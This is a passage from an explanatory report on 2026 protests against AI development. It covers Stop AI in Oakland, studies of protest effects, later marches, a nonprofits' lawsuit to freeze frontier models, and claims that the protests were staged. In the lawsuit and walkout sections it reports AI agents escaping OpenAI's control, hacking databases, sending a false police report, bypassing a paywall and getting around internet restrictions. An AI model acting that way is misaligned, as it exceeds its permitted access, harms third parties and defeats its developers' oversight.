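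Arrests also attract reporters. News outlets in Britain and Israel covered Wynd Kaufmyn's week in jail for the 2025 blockade. No outlet that far away is known to have named Stop AI when covering its protests in Oakland.

### What studies of other protests suggest

There is good evidence that protests can change votes and opinions, but most of it comes from protests that were much bigger or more disruptive than the ones in Oakland.

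*Agenda Seeding* (2020), by the political scientist Omar Wasow, compares black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 with newspaper coverage, speeches in Congress, opinion polls and election results. In counties close to nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points, while violence by protesters had the opposite effect.

Places with riots differ from places without them in many other ways. To separate the effect of the riots from these differences, Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King. Rain keeps people off the streets but has no obvious effect on how they vote seven months later, so a difference in voting between wet and dry places was probably due to the unrest. He estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of the white vote towards the Republicans, and even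 1.5% could matter in such a close election.

Wasow's study supports Stop AI's decision to stay peaceful, especially a few weeks after someone attacked Altman's home, but it gives less reason to expect a quiet picket to have much effect. Wasow found that nonviolent protest influenced the press most when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters, because the coverage then turned to the rights they were demanding. There were no known attacks or arrests at the noon protests. The civil rights movement also had mass support and campaigned for years.

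A small radical group might still help more moderate ones. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this idea in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement, and the researchers varied how radical the second group's tactics and agenda were. When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, people supported the moderate group more because it looked reasonable by comparison. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

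Stop AI has a radical agenda but did not use radical tactics in Oakland. If the experiments are a good guide, the noon protests did little for moderate groups such as PauseAI. The earlier blockades might have helped them more, although chaining a door on a Saturday is mild compared with destroying property. Participants in the experiments had also just read about both a moderate and a radical group, whereas hardly anyone following the trial would have learned enough about Stop AI to compare it with other groups.

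There is some evidence of the same effect outside an experiment. For *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, one of the groups Stop AI had copied, disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, though other events that week could explain part of the rise. Since a week of disruption on Britain's busiest motorway was followed by a rise of only 2.6 points, a few people with banners on a plaza probably had little effect.

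Protests can also matter by recruiting people. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam and colleagues studied the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. They also used rain, comparing places where it rained that day with places where it didn't. Where it was dry, more people came, the local movement was stronger afterwards, and more people voted Republican in 2010. The rallies seem to have brought together people who went on organising for more than a year.

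Recruitment is the most plausible way for a small, repeated protest to have an effect, since a passer-by who stops to talk on Tuesday can come back on Thursday. There is no sign that this happened in Oakland. Only about 20 members of Stop AI attended the press conference when Kaufmyn's trial opened, and a group that had recruited many people in May would probably have brought more to support a colleague facing jail.

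A small effect on public opinion would be impossible to detect. If a few lunchtime protests changed the minds of 500 of Alameda County's about 1.6 million residents, that would be a decent result, but a poll of 1,000 residents would probably include none of them.

Opinion was also moving against AI before the trial. The Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Many people were therefore already worried about AI, but the protesters still had to convince them that governments should ban it, which is a much bigger step.

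### The protests that followed

Activists held several more protests between July and October:

| Date | Place | Turnout | Organisers | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind offices, San Francisco | Hundreds | Unclear; banners read "Stop the AI Race" and "Pause AI" | An end to the race, or a pause |
| 10 August | OpenAI's office in Washington | More than 30, of whom police arrested 13 | Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT | That politicians "Dump Big Tech" |
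| 17 September | Dreamforce conference, San Francisco | About two dozen | Apparently Stop the AI Race | An end to the race |
| 20 October | OpenAI's headquarters, San Francisco, and sites across the country | About two dozen in San Francisco | Irreplaceable and its partners | A freeze on AI development until there are rules |

The July march was the largest of these in San Francisco. Hunter (2026) reports in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* that the marchers met at OpenAI's headquarters and crossed the Fourth Street bridge on the way to Anthropic. One of their banners read "AI is not inevitable". The march resembled one that Stop the AI Race had held earlier past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and that march influenced it more than anything in Oakland did.

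It was also on a Saturday. The San Francisco protests on 17 September and 20 October were on weekdays, like the noon protests, and each drew about two dozen people. Holding protests on weekends may be the most practical lesson for Stop AI, since people with jobs can't easily come to a plaza at noon on a weekday.

The August protest in Washington was closer to Stop AI's older methods. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* that students occupied the building's lobby for two hours with a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future". Police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. The Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and QuitGPT said in a joint statement that the protest was one of many actions that month in more than 20 states. Raya Gupta, a student organiser, said her generation had no guarantee of clean drinking water or jobs after college, and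 complained that big technology companies were buying elections. She did not mention extinction in the remarks Wilkins quotes.

QuitGPT was at the Oakland courthouse on the first day of the trial, more than a week before the first noon protest was scheduled. Its presence connects Oakland and Washington, but it doesn't show that the events in Oakland led to those in Washington, because QuitGPT already existed and opposed OpenAI before the trial began.

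In September the protesters again chose an event that would attract reporters anyway. About two dozen people protested on the final morning of Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's annual conference, as Torrez (2026) reported for KTVU in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. The timing was also good. Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, noted that Dario Amodei had just endorsed slowing the AI race and that OpenAI had postponed its plan to sell shares to the public. Hardly any AI executive had supported the protesters' demand in May, but by September Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, accepted a milder version of it, although he still opposed a pause.

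The October walkout had much broader backing. KQED reported that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded the group Irreplaceable in August to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and press for federal laws. It organised rallies across 50 cities and college campuses. In San Francisco, people held signs such as "Water For People, Not Data Centers", and Max Blair, an organiser with Stop the AI Race, spoke.

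Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organisations, including Stop the AI Race, the Sunrise Movement, the consumer group Public Citizen and the union National Nurses United. Stop AI is not on the list. It may have declined to join, or Irreplaceable may have chosen not to invite a group that blocks doors and wants to destroy most chatbots, or may not have considered inviting it.

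The coalition looks like the crowd Thairath Online described in Oakland in May, when representatives of nurses and unions spoke alongside climate campaigners. Some of the same people may have taken part in both. But the Thai report named no organisations, and nurses had their own reasons to object to AI in hospitals. The resemblance probably means many groups were turning against AI at the same time.

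The July break-in by OpenAI's agents and the reports of similar incidents that followed are a better explanation for the autumn's activity than the noon protests, because they did far more to make AI look dangerous.

### The nonprofits' lawsuit

On 12 November, four nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco Superior Court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which by then ran Musk's AI business. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (Public Citizen, 2026) describes the target more narrowly, as advanced systems that "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks".

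The nonprofits had sued both sides of the Oakland case. The flyer that protesters gave Drew in Oakland, with the slogan "Everyone Sucks Here", also faulted both sides.

They are relying on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The law works partly by borrowing. If a company breaks some other law in the course of its business, a plaintiff can sue over that under this one. A court can then order the company to stop, although it can't award damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

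- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
- developing AGI or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack into other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community's health or interferes with its use of property. A factory polluting a neighbourhood is a typical example.

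Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they meet this requirement because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from the California Medical Association, whose staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy. Timing should be less of a problem than it was for Musk, because plaintiffs have four years to sue under this law and the companies are still doing what the nonprofits object to.

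The nonprofits are on firmest ground when they describe things that have already happened. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they begin with the July escape from OpenAI. They then list other incidents, in which AI agents:

- tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library;
- got into an Australian government health database;
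- sent a false report to the Philadelphia police;
- bypassed a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia.

A judge would not need a new legal theory to call breaking into computers unlawful. But an order to prevent hacking would be much narrower than a freeze on all new models. The companies could also argue that they had fixed the faults behind these incidents.

The claim that developing AGI is unlawful is much harder to support, because no California law bans it. The nonprofits have to persuade a judge that the danger makes it a nuisance or an unfair practice, and they cite the executives' own warnings. They quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", which he followed by predicting "great companies" in the meantime. That remark sounds at least half like a joke, but Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly"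 is more serious.

Anthropic's filing for its sale of shares, dated 10 November, may be more useful evidence. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund, Anthropic warned investors that an AI catastrophe could be too large for the insurance industry to cover. This is harder to dismiss than a remark on a stage because companies can get into legal trouble for misleading investors, but their lawyers also have good reason to list any risk they can think of.

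Even a judge who takes the danger seriously might not think a court should deal with it. California courts can refuse to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complicated questions of economic policy, which they prefer to leave to legislators. Whether the country should stop developing its most valuable technology is surely such a question. The midterm elections may have made legislation more likely. Swenson reports that the Democrats who won back control of Congress were stressing the need to regulate AI.

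If the case survives, it could become the trial the Oakland protesters wanted, since it is about the safety risks that Judge Gonzalez Rogers largely kept out of Musk's trial. An injunction would still give Stop AI less than it demands, because it would cover only five companies and leave their existing models running.

No plaintiff is known to have taken part in the Oakland protests, and Irreplaceable did not exist until three months after the first protest was due. But the October walkout does connect the case to the wider protest movement, including Stop the AI Race. As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling and no response filed by any of the companies.

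Government lawyers may have more influence than either the nonprofits or the protesters. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's safety. In September he asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October. A company spokesperson said OpenAI's September pause came after Florida's request, although OpenAI also linked the pause to an agent that had got around its internet restrictions. The company is not known to have mentioned protesters as a reason.

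Plaintiffs in a separate lawsuit accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. If the plaintiffs win, the companies could find it harder to make the kind of deal that Stop the AI Race wants, unless the government approves it.

### Were the protests manufactured?

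Some critics think these protests are staged. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), an article on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, covers demonstrations in San Francisco, at OpenAI's office in Bellevue, Washington, and in Poland. It puts "protests" in quotation marks and describes a "small but vocal contingent" marching outside OpenAI and Anthropic and warning of rogue agents and human extinction.

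She is right that the protests were small and that somebody had planned the T-shirts. Irreplaceable is also a professional organisation, with a jobs page on its website. But almost every protest has organisers, and many of the most famous were carefully planned. To show that the panic was manufactured, a critic would need evidence that the marchers did not believe what they were saying, or that hardly anyone else shared their worries.

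The second charge is easy to check against the Pew survey, in which half of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI in 2025. The first is harder to check, but the arrests count against it. Thirteen students in Washington accepted arrest, and Kaufmyn went to jail at 69. Accepting arrest is partly a way to get attention, so these were performances in a sense, but people don't usually go to jail for a cause they don't believe in.

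No organiser is known to have answered Eastman directly. Irreplaceable says it aims to give voice to people's anxiety and anger, which implies that those feelings existed before the group did. The nonprofits' lawsuit contains a stronger reply, that the companies themselves raised the alarm. After listing the defendants' warnings, Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs added, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

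That reply is more convincing about fear of AI than about the remedies the protesters want. Someone can worry about AI, and even believe Amodei's 25% estimate, without wanting to freeze its development. Half the country is concerned about AI, but only about two dozen people came to OpenAI's headquarters on a Tuesday in October to demand a freeze.

The word "manufactured" fits the Oakland protests even less well. Stop AI relied mostly on part-time volunteers, and its known props were banners and signs. None of its members were quoted, though a well-funded publicity campaign would probably have achieved that.
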